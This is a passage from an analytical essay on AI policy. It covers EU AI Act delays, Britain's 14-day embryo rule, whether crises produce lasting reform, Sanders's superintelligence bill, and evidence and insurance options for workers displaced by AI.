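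Anderson and Rainie state that the canvass was not a scientific sample. The university invited more than 4,000 people, fewer than one in ten responded, and invitees could pass the link on to others. The percentages describe only the people who answered, not experts in general.

The evidence for putting institutions first is even thinner. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* (2026) reports no multiple-choice question about whether institutions should lead. That theme comes from essays answering a question that included "What actions must we take right now", so respondents who preferred to wait would have had to reject its premise. When asked how well most people would adjust, 53% expected them to be very or somewhat resilient, and 45% expected them to be only a little resilient or not at all. Respondent Adam Thierer, a technology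 policy expert, welcomed the challenge because people have "such remarkable coping capabilities".

In his essay, Fernando Barrio, who teaches law in London, says he thinks much of what people call adaptation is only coping. Someone who learns to phrase an appeal so that an algorithm accepts it has adapted, but resilience would include being able to question the system and refuse an unjust result. He expects countries with strong institutions to be able to contest AI in this way and others to find it hard to refuse.

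Krieger (2026), a philosopher in Lucerne, argues that societies should cope with AI disruption through measures that include safety testing, legal accountability, international coordination against misuse and procedures through which people can keep revising their norms. He is harder to classify because he also writes that the disruption "cannot be solved in the traditional sense" and that societies should give up the illusion of technical containment, which sounds like a case for muddling through. He wants citizens to demand "institutional accountability", and he treats governance as a continuing practice that no single law can complete.

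Krieger thinks AI disruption has no solution. He finds concepts such as fairness and justice too vague and contested, so he would rely on procedural values. But he also wants the procedures to take account of everyone affected and to prevent concentrations of power, and both are ideas about fairness. Somebody would have to settle these ideas, at least provisionally, before the procedures could start, so even his approach needs some initial rules.

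### The EU AI Act

The European Union has tried early rulemaking on a large scale. In 2021, the European Commission proposed its AI Act, which sorted AI systems by how risky their use was. The law would ban a few uses outright. High-risk uses, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams, have to meet detailed requirements, as the European Commission's *AI Act* explains. Most AI would face few duties or none.

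In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which people could use to write a poem or to screen job applicants. The EU's draft AI Act was organised by use and had no obvious place for such a model. Before the Act was finished, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with different parts due to apply over the following three years.

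The high-risk rules then ran into trouble because the technical standards they depend on were late. A company that follows an official standard counts as complying with the matching legal requirement. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the law's general wording requires. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first of the standards came out only in October 2026. Work to set up national oversight was also behind schedule.

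According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission proposed amendments to the EU AI Act on 19 November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026. The first high-risk rules would have applied six days later.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
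| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and exams | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement was partial. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) stresses that the existing bans and the duties for general-purpose models still apply. But the last of the high-risk rules will now take effect seven years after the Commission proposed them.

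The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay mainly to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo instead blames the law itself. She argues that the Act overregulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems, and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, the same dispute will return in 2027.

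Both explanations may be true. The standards were late, but broad and demanding requirements also take longer to turn into technical standards. In some of the changes, lawmakers conceded part of Raposo's case. For example, they narrowed the definition of a safety component because the old one risked putting too many systems in the high-risk group. They also softened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI.

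The delay makes future deadlines less credible. A company that prepared early for August 2026 got less for its money than a rival that bet on a postponement, and others will remember that before the next deadline. This is a mild form of Acemoglu's problem, since the legislature could move the date again.

On the other hand, the amendments took about eight months, while the original law took three years. The EU used them to add protection as well as to remove burdens. The new ban covers systems intended to make the forbidden images, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers could add the ban to an existing list with existing penalties, which is much easier than writing a new law.

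### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain's limit on embryo research has needed far less revision. Researchers may not keep a human embryo beyond 14 days, or beyond the appearance of the primitive streak (a line of cells that shows where the body's axis will form) if that comes earlier. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and Parliament enacted it in 1990. Many other countries have adopted it, according to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses this research in Britain.

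BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) reports that Warnock freely admitted the number was arbitrary. She wanted a limit that was easy to enforce, and "everyone can count up to 14". The limit still had some biological basis, because the law also referred to the primitive streak.

The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory came well before anyone could break it. Doctors were already creating embryos for fertility treatment, but Bristows' *Human embryo research* describes growing one for longer than that as "a purely imaginary notion" at the time. Scientists did not develop techniques that made it feasible until 2016. The limit is a very clear example of a rule set in advance, but its first quarter of a century is weak evidence that such rules last, because hardly anyone has a reason to fight a ban on something nobody can do.

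The first serious test of the 14-day limit on embryo research began in 2016. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, many scientists think that studying embryos for longer would help them understand pregnancy loss and congenital disorders. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that favours an extension, says the limit also discourages projects that would come close to day 14 without crossing it.

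In November 2024 the regulator decided to recommend letting researchers apply, case by case, to study embryos beyond 14 days, up to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Only Parliament can make that change. When asked about the recommendation in July 2025, a health minister replied that the government had "no current plans" to extend the limit (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025).

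Both sides claim public support. The Progress Educational Trust cites opinion polls from 2017 and 2022 and a public dialogue in 2023, all of which suggested that people were open to an extension. Right To Life UK, which opposes embryo research, cites "overwhelming opposition" in responses to the regulator's consultation. Both claims can be accurate, because consultation responses come from people who chose to take part and often feel strongly, rather than from a sample selected by pollsters. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) describes a gathering of more than 100 people, which may be a better source because its members were to learn about the subject before they discussed it.

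The limit remains in place against the advice of the regulator that enforces it, although scientists have been able to break it for ten years. Principle is part of the reason. The regulator's chief executive, Peter Thompson, acknowledges that some people oppose all embryo research and that others want scientists to learn more about the first 14 days before going further.

The rule has probably lasted partly because of inertia. In 2023 the regulator proposed wider reforms of the 1990 Act, and PoliticsHome reports that the government never formally responded. If longer studies would help to prevent miscarriages, keeping the rule harms people who want children. We can't tell from a rule's age alone whether it has lasted because it is good or because changing it is too much trouble.

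### Why one rule needed more revision

An inspector can check the embryo limit from a laboratory's dated records. Checking an AI hiring tool requires an agreed way to judge whether the tool is accurate enough and whether people supervise it properly, which the missing standards were supposed to provide. Britain also created its licensing authority in the same Act as the limit, whereas the EU passed its law first and relied on standards bodies and 27 national governments to build the rest in time.

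The embryo rule also covers something that doesn't change. A human embryo on its fourteenth day is at the same stage of development as it was in 1984, but AI models change every few months, and a rule that fits this year's models may not fit next year's. Far more money also depends on what AI companies are allowed to sell than on what embryologists are allowed to do after the fourteenth day, so the EU faced stronger pressure to delay its AI rules.

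These two cases suggest which AI rules are likely to need the least revision, though they are too few to establish a general pattern. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours resembles the embryo limit because anyone can count the hours, although people will argue over what qualifies as an incident. The computing operations in the FRONTIER Act's threshold can also be counted, but a training method that needs fewer operations could let a dangerous model fall below it. Burnham's principle that humans must always keep control of AI is the hardest to enforce because there is no agreed way to measure control.

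### Do early rules regulate the wrong thing?

Critics of early rules can cite two omissions in the AI Act, both of which lawmakers later fixed by adding provisions. The 2021 draft did not provide for general-purpose models, and the final 2024 law did not ban AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent.

The opposite mistake, restricting something useful, is harder to find and correct. Victims of an abusive app can complain to a legislator, but people who would have benefited from a product that nobody built don't know who they are. Raposo's criticism of the high-risk rules and the scientists' case against the 14-day limit both object to this kind of mistake. The objection is therefore strongest against bans and detailed requirements, and much weaker against duties to report or to allow outside testing.

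An imperfect early draft of a law can also be useful. When ChatGPT appeared, European lawmakers already had a draft to debate and amend as the technology changed, and their rules for general-purpose models began to apply less than three years later. The US Congress had no such draft and still had no law on frontier models in November 2026. The draft explains only part of the difference, since European governments were already more willing to regulate.

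Warnock's committee avoided much of the forecasting problem by tying its limit to the embryo's age, which was what troubled people, rather than to any technique, so the limit still made sense when new techniques arrived in 2016. It fits less well now that scientists can build embryo-like structures from stem cells, without an egg or sperm. The HFEA says the arguments about the 14-day rule are well known, unlike those about these structures, so Britain will have to work out what troubles people about them before it can set a time limit for them.

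## Do crises lead to lasting reform?

Warnock's committee had time to deliberate because no laboratory could yet break the limit it proposed. Legislators more often act after something has gone badly wrong, and some people who have given up on getting AI rules early expect a crisis to create the political will. History partly supports them. Crises usually draw attention to a problem and sometimes lead to a law, but fewer lead to a law that still works decades later.

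### Windows for reform

The political scientist John Kingdon asked in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments take up some problems and ignore others. He described three largely independent streams: conditions that people have come to see as problems, proposals that specialists are working on, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. Now and then a policy window opens, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often brief chance to join the streams. Attention soon moves elsewhere, so a proposal that is drafted only after the window opens will probably come too late.

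A focusing event is a rare, visible shock that draws attention to a problem and opens such a window. Kingdon also applied the term to powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences. Birkland (2018) considers this too broad and reserves the term for sudden, rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time.

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Interest groups often responded by trying to expand or contain the issue. But an issue can dominate the agenda for months without any change in the law. Focusing events also work differently at different times and in different fields, according to a later overview, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*.

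### Chatham House's three crises

Chatham House applied this idea to AI in March 2026. Its researchers doubt that governments will agree on binding international rules before a crisis, because the United States and China put national advantage first and regulators have far less money than AI companies. In 2023, for instance, Britain committed £100 million over two years to its new AI Safety Institute, less than major labs spend in a week.

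To find out when a crisis leads to lasting rules, the researchers did desk research on three earlier crises and interviewed experts. They chose crises that differed in global impact, in how far countries depended on one another for a good outcome, and in the type of response. They concluded that four factors matter:

- **Framing:** people see the event as a shared threat that justifies exceptional measures, and not as an isolated failure.
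- **Legitimate authority:** somebody can decide quickly, and others accept their right to do so.
- **Existing pathways:** laws, forums or emergency procedures are already there to turn decisions into action.
- **Aligned incentives:** enough powerful people benefit from the reform to keep it going afterwards.

| Crisis | Scale | Who led the response | What lasted, according to Chatham House |
|---|---|---|---|
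| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | More than $2 trillion in asset value lost | Central banks and finance ministries | The Financial Stability Board, the Basel III capital rules and the US Dodd-Frank Act |
| WannaCry ransomware, May 2017 | Over 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day; about $8 billion worldwide | Security companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre | A more centralised British response to cyberattacks, but few international rules |
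| COVID-19, 2019–22 | Over 7 million recorded deaths and an estimated 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths | National governments, each in its own way | Little or no durable international machinery |

The 2008 financial crisis is the strongest example of a crisis leading to lasting reform. It hit every major economy at once, regulators understood how panic spreads between banks, and they already had institutions to work through. Under one reform, a bank that scores above a threshold on a set formula automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. Poorer countries also suffered from the crisis but had little say in the new rules.

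Even these reforms did not fully last. In 2018 the US Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically face the strictest rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in 2023. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve partly blamed its looser supervision after the change.

WannaCry locked people's files and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. It cost Britain's National Health Service (NHS) £92 million and forced hospitals to cancel appointments and procedures. Chatham House writes that over 34% of NHS trusts found their files encrypted, but that figure seems too high. The National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted about a third of English trusts, and fewer than half of those had infected computers. Many of the others had shut down their systems as a precaution.

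Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, and many organisations had not installed it. A lone researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Britain then improved its crisis response, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped again during the PHP emergency. But that emergency also showed that many organisations still don't install patches.

During the pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) could advise governments but not compel them, and people argued about where the virus came from and whether to trust experts. Chatham House treats this as the outcome to avoid with AI. An AI disaster could easily start similar arguments, because the company involved would hold most of the evidence and rival governments would have reasons to blame each other.

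Three cases can't establish which of the four factors matter. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and three crises can cover at most three of them. By the end, the chapter has also replaced one of the factors, aligned incentives, with the much narrower condition that harm falls equally on all major powers.

Chatham House also judges the two crises by different standards. It counts WannaCry as a success because of reforms within Britain, but COVID-19 as a failure because international reforms were weak. The pandemic looks better by the domestic standard, since Britain set up a new Health Security Agency in 2021. Some international reform followed too, when WHO's members amended their binding health regulations in 2024.

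All three crises are also famous. A sample of famous crises leaves out the shocks that people have forgotten because nothing came of them, so it can't show how often a shock leads to reform. Chatham House accepts that its chapter is "not a comprehensive crisis audit" and concludes only that reform after a crisis goes better when institutions and expertise already exist. An American drug disaster from the 1930s supports that conclusion and also illustrates the role of draft legislation.

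### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the product's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test its safety, which no law required. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining stock only on a technicality. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one didn't, so the label was false. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to act.

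A bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law had been before Congress since 1933. The Senate had passed versions of it, but manufacturers resisted, and legislators argued over which agency should police advertising. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths became known.

Congress could move so quickly because a bill was already drafted, but the deaths led it to add the law's most important section, a requirement that companies show a new drug to be safe before they sell it. That requirement would have saved Massengill's customers. If no one had died, some version of the bill might still have passed, though probably later and without that section.

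The 1938 Act is still the basis of American drug regulation. Congress strengthened it in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Companies then had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Congress again built on a pending bill.

Supporters of early AI rules could take some comfort from this. Even if the FRONTIER Act never passes in ordinary times, Congress could work from it after a disaster. But Massengill's customers died before Congress passed a rule that somebody could have written in 1933. The FDA was also able to recall the poison by assigning most of its inspectors to the job, whereas nobody can recall a published AI model.

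### Powers that outlast the emergency

A crisis can cause lasting change that isn't reform. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the US government takes on new powers during wars and depressions and gives back only some of them afterwards, a pattern he called a ratchet. By the time the emergency ends, officials are used to the powers, some citizens benefit from them, and courts may have approved them.

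The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, passed during the First World War, is a well-documented example of a crisis law that lasted. It gave the president control over certain financial transactions in wartime. In March 1933, more than 14 years after the fighting stopped, Roosevelt cited it when he closed every bank in the country to stop a panic. Congress approved the closure three days later and extended the power to any national emergency declared by a president. In 1973 a Senate committee reported that the country had been in a declared state of emergency for 40 years, and counted 470 provisions of law that gave the president extraordinary powers. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

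Roosevelt's use of the old law may well have been justified, since the panic was real and most banks soon reopened. But Higgs points out that nobody in 1917 had decided to give presidents this power in peacetime. Some emergency measures do end. The United States abolished wartime rationing after 1945, and most countries lifted their pandemic restrictions. These examples don't contradict Higgs, who was writing about the overall size and reach of government, but they mean we can't assume every emergency power will stay.

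The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 only partly fits his argument. It ended after 18 days, but officials still claim the power it was based on.

Whether a measure lasts probably depends as much on how easily it can be undone as on whether it was a good idea. President Biden created a Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021, after Russian hackers broke into several federal agencies. The board investigated major incidents so that others could learn from them. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025 without needing a vote in Congress. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that lawmakers want Trump to bring the board back to examine the outages of November 2026. By contrast, the 1917 powers remained law because removing them took an act of Congress.

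### Harm without a focusing event

A gradual disruption may never create an opportunity for reform. Suppose AI leads law firms to take on 5% fewer trainees each year than the year before. After ten years they would be training about 40% fewer lawyers, but no single year's drop would be large enough to make the news. The graduates who missed out would be scattered across the country, and most would not know whether AI was the reason.

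The death of Rock Hudson eventually opened a policy window for AIDS. It would hardly count as a focusing event by Birkland's definition, because he was one man and the disease had already killed thousands, but it fits Kingdon's looser idea of a powerful symbol. So a slow harm can reach the top of the agenda without a disaster, but its victims may wait years for a symbol that the public cares about. Even then the response may fall short. Chatham House cites climate change as an example of a problem where governments' commitments don't match its scale.

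Elections can also create an opportunity for reform without a disaster. In the November 2026 midterms, American voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centre development, according to Giella. But data centres are large buildings in particular places, so their neighbours can easily organise against them. Postdocs who can't find a job in mathematics and workers whose skills slowly fade because AI does the interesting part of their job have no comparable local majority.

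### Do repeated crises teach institutions only to react?

Frequent crises could also make prevention harder. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, calls this the "capacity inversion problem". As crises become more frequent, institutions get more immediate benefit from rapid response than from deep expertise, so they invest in response. Analysts who could have worked on prevention spend their time on the latest emergency, and forecasters leave because people keep interrupting their work. Eventually the institutions react very well but no longer understand their problems well enough to prevent them.

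Sahoo is writing about a future in which governments hand many decisions to AI that is as capable as people. He models an institution's capacity C, meaning its ability to question and change what the AI recommends:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − α)

Here D is the share of decisions the institution leaves to AI, δ is the yearly loss of capacity from delegating them, and α is a further loss that applies only when people don't use their own judgement. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so an institution that delegates everything would lose 17% of its capacity a year, and half of it in under four years. In his baseline simulation, institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years.

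This is a theoretical result. The equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. Sahoo tries slower and faster rates of loss and is reassured to find a point of no return every time, after anywhere from 8 to 50 years. But because capacity can't grow in the equation, almost any rate he chooses will produce a decline.

Sahoo's one check against real data gives his argument little support. He estimates that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after inflation, and that its share of all federal spending fell from about 86% to 52%. Those shares can't be right, because the government spent around $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is roughly 5% of that. The fall in dollars could still be real, but it depends on how he sorted programmes into prevention and crisis response, and he notes that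 the data cover only one country and one period.

There is better evidence that politicians have an incentive to neglect prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US election results with disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, even though each dollar spent on preparation saved an estimated $15 in later damage. The study shows that elected officials gain little by paying agencies to prevent disasters, but it doesn't show that agencies lose the ability to prevent them.

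The cases from 2026 and earlier are mixed. After WannaCry, Britain became better at responding to cyberattacks, but old systems stayed unpatched, much as Sahoo would predict. PHP's maintainers, however, used their emergency to change the decision procedure that had caused the delay. A small team could do that quickly because the people who lived through the crisis also controlled the rules.

Sahoo's main remedy is to give prevention its own budget, which can't be spent on crises and which only a supermajority can change. He accepts that this is wasteful, because some experts will be working on distant risks while an emergency response is short of staff. A legislature would also have to adopt the protected budget, and if Healy and Malhotra are right, voters won't reward it for doing so.

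### Senator Sanders's national emergency

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. As Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, this had no legal effect, because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Sanders was asking Congress for a permanent law, not emergency powers, and he already had a bill.

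He and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. As Sanders and Casar summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would:

- ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models
- create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities
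- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

The bill's pause is temporary, but its ban would be a standing rule and its new agency would change institutions. The bill would also require federal approval before advanced models are released, according to Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. This would resemble the system that Congress created for drugs in 1938.

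Sanders called AI an emergency to win support for this programme, which is what Chatham House means by framing. He suggested that the November outages might be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns" in finance, healthcare and other essential systems. The Trump administration repeated that the outages were not major coordinated cyberattacks, and Trump said he wasn't worried. Birkland describes this kind of contest, in which one side tries to expand an issue and the other tries to contain it. The evidence so far favours the administration's view of the outages.

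The case for the bill doesn't depend on the outages, though. Sanders told the Senate that he "would rather be safe than sorry", which is an argument for acting before the harm. His comparisons fit this argument less well, because in both of them the authorities act after people have been hurt. He said that they would investigate a manufacturer whose toys had killed children and close a restaurant that had made its customers ill.

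The midterms improved the prospects for Sanders's bill. It had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, but Democrats won both chambers, and he plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. He is also due to chair the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, which will let him hold hearings. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, sees the speech as preparation for the 2028 elections as well. Passing the bill may be more realistic after those elections, because the president can veto it until then.

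A disaster could change that quickly, and the wording of the pending bills would then matter a great deal. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence includes AI that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might well decide that the definition covers models millions of people already use. Congress had argued over its drug bill for more than four years before the Massengill deaths, but if an AI disaster happened in early 2027, legislators might have only a few weeks to decide whether they meant to ban those models.

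## Should displaced workers get emergency aid or permanent insurance?

AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by mid-2026. The clearest losses were among people in their early twenties, in occupations such as software engineering and customer service. A government can wait until layoffs jump and then vote emergency aid, as Congress did in 2020, or it can set up permanent insurance that pays whenever someone loses a job or has to take a worse one. The results of earlier programmes mostly favour permanent insurance for people who already have jobs, but it does little for people who never get hired.

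### What do the employment data show?

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used payroll records up to July 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

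The researchers controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a bad year for technology companies can't easily explain the result. But interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and many firms had overhired during the pandemic. A firm shrinking for those reasons may also start with its youngest staff.

At a Hoover Institution event in March 2026, Brynjolfsson said that the decline was still growing. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by July his new dashboard, which follows 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations, showed a decline of over 4% a year for 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations. Karin Kimbrough, LinkedIn's chief economist, said at the Hoover event that AI had led to about 1.3 million new job postings, but that hiring had stopped in some fields, including medical transcription and copywriting.

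Other studies find almost no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they ruled out average effects larger than about 1% on either pay or hours. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale University compared how fast the mix of occupations across the US economy had changed since ChatGPT's release with how fast it changed after earlier technologies arrived, and found no discernible disruption.

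These findings are compatible because workers in their early twenties in exposed occupations are a small part of any workforce, so a sharp fall among them barely moves a national average. The Danish data also end in 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then, so they can't rule out effects from 2026 models.

All this research depends on deciding which jobs are exposed to AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure. Some track what people use chatbots for, while others estimate what AI could do. Lichtenberg reports that the measures differ most for the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

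Employers' explanations don't help much in identifying layoffs caused by AI. Meta cited a pivot to AI when it laid off 8,000 people in May 2026, but a company that hired too many people has an obvious reason to blame AI instead. According to *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Brookings, several analyses warn that nobody has reliable indicators of job losses caused by AI.

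Of the 16 economists the Wall Street Journal surveyed in June, eight expected no net change in jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Even with no net change, millions of people could lose their jobs and have to find new ones.

The slow decline could also speed up suddenly. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of automation-related job losses come in the first year of a recession. That research describes past recessions and older machines, but if AI follows the same pattern, employers will make most of the cuts within a few months. A programme that legislators start designing when the recession begins will then miss many of the people it is meant to help.

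### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement called "We Must Act Now". Brynjolfsson organised it with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. It warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The signatories want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study this and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would make AI complement people.

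Korinek explained the urgency in the organisers' press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026): "We cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation." Most signatories don't work for AI companies, but some do, including Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic.

The statement names no programme, budget or deadline, and doesn't mention who should pay. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) explains that the organisers got broad agreement by keeping the statement vague. The signatories include Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, a libertarian who disagrees with him on many issues. Within two days, nearly 2,000 people had signed.

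John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution replied that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, who did sign, answered that AI companies are in effect trying to displace people from meaningful work, so steering has to come first.

Cochrane's objection is a good argument against steering, because an official who wants AI to complement workers has to guess which products will do that. It is a much weaker argument against insurance, because an insurer doesn't have to predict which jobs will disappear, only to recognise a loss when it happens and know how much to pay. The statement allows for both, and its signatories would probably agree more easily on insurance than on steering.

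### The main tools

Most proposals for helping displaced workers use one or more of six tools. An automatic stabiliser is a benefit that rises by rule in a downturn, without a new vote. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Under short-time work, an employer cuts hours instead of staff and the state replaces part of the lost pay.

| Tool | What starts the payments | What the worker gets | Main weakness |
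|---|---|---|---|
| One-off payment | A new law | A fixed sum | Takes no account of how much each person lost |
| Temporary extension of unemployment benefit | A new law | More money, or more weeks of it | Needs another vote when it expires |
| Automatic stabiliser | A rule, such as unemployment above a set rate | The same, without the vote | Average figures can miss trouble in one occupation |
| Short-time work | An employer cuts hours | Part of the pay for the lost hours | Can preserve jobs that have no future |
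| Wage insurance | A displaced worker takes a lower-paid job | Part of the pay gap, for a limited time | Pays nothing to people who find no work |
| Retraining | A displaced worker enrols | A course, often with income support | Someone has to guess which skills employers will want |

One-off payments and temporary extensions are ad hoc responses. The others can be standing rules, although legislatures often change their terms in a crisis.

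### What did emergency aid achieve in the pandemic?

In March 2020 Congress acted very fast for a legislature. Within weeks of the first shutdowns, it added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit, let people claim for longer, and covered self-employed and gig workers, whom the ordinary system excludes.

Legislators wanted to replace the wages people lost during the pandemic, but many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a different supplement for each person, so everyone got the same one. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated in 2020 that about three-quarters of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned at work. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion from the aid programmes.

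Even so, the supplement did most of what Congress wanted. Ganong and colleagues later used bank records to follow recipients. Their spending rose a lot when the supplement arrived, and the supplement slowed their return to work only slightly. The effect on work was small partly because few jobs were available, so the same supplement might discourage work more in ordinary times.

The $600 supplement expired at the end of July 2020, when more than 10% of the workforce was still unemployed, because Congress couldn't agree on what should follow. If the law had tied the supplement to the unemployment rate instead of a fixed end date, payments would have continued.

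Ordinary unemployment insurance still has serious gaps. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* finds that benefit claims have not risen with unemployment in 2026, which suggests that many people who lose their jobs get no benefits. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* therefore proposes a national minimum benefit, wider eligibility and automatic triggers that expand support when layoffs spike.

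The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* also favours repairing existing programmes over inventing new ones for AI. It cites Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's estimate that industrial robots lowered US employment between 1990 and 2007 without causing mass unemployment, since most people found other work. This is reassuring only if AI leaves enough other work. But better unemployment insurance would help either way, and states could now start upgrading the computer systems that run it.

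### Short-time work

Germany's short-time work scheme, Kurzarbeit, existed before it was first used in a modern recession and is always available to employers. AI Frontiers credits it with helping Germany become the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis.

In *Does short-time work save jobs?* (2016), Almut Balleer and colleagues separated the effect of the scheme's payments that rose automatically under existing rules from the effect of the extra generosity that the government added during the crisis. The automatic part saved jobs at a reasonable cost, while the discretionary part had no measurable effect. One explanation is that employers who already know the rules hold on to staff as soon as orders fall, whereas a change announced halfway through a recession comes after many employers have decided whether to lay people off. The study covers one country,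 but few others compare standing rules with emergency measures so directly.

Kurzarbeit suits a temporary fall in demand. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied a similar Italian scheme and found that it kept people in their jobs while the subsidy lasted but gave them no lasting benefit when their firm's troubles were permanent. A translation agency whose customers have switched to AI probably won't recover, but a few months of subsidised hours could still give its translators an income while they look for other work.

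### Trade Adjustment Assistance and the China shock

Trade Adjustment Assistance, or TAA, is the closest American precedent for a programme for workers displaced by AI. Congress created it in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It offered retraining, longer income support and help with job searches, but workers first had to petition the Labor Department and show that trade was a cause of their layoff.

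Benjamin Hyman tested whether the retraining programme worked in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Some officials who handled petitions were stricter than others, so similar groups of workers could get different decisions by chance. Hyman compared such groups using records on about 300,000 displaced workers. After ten years, those who got into the programme had earned roughly $50,000 more in total, even though they gave up income while they trained. Their yearly earnings advantage had disappeared by the tenth year, perhaps because their new skills had become outdated.

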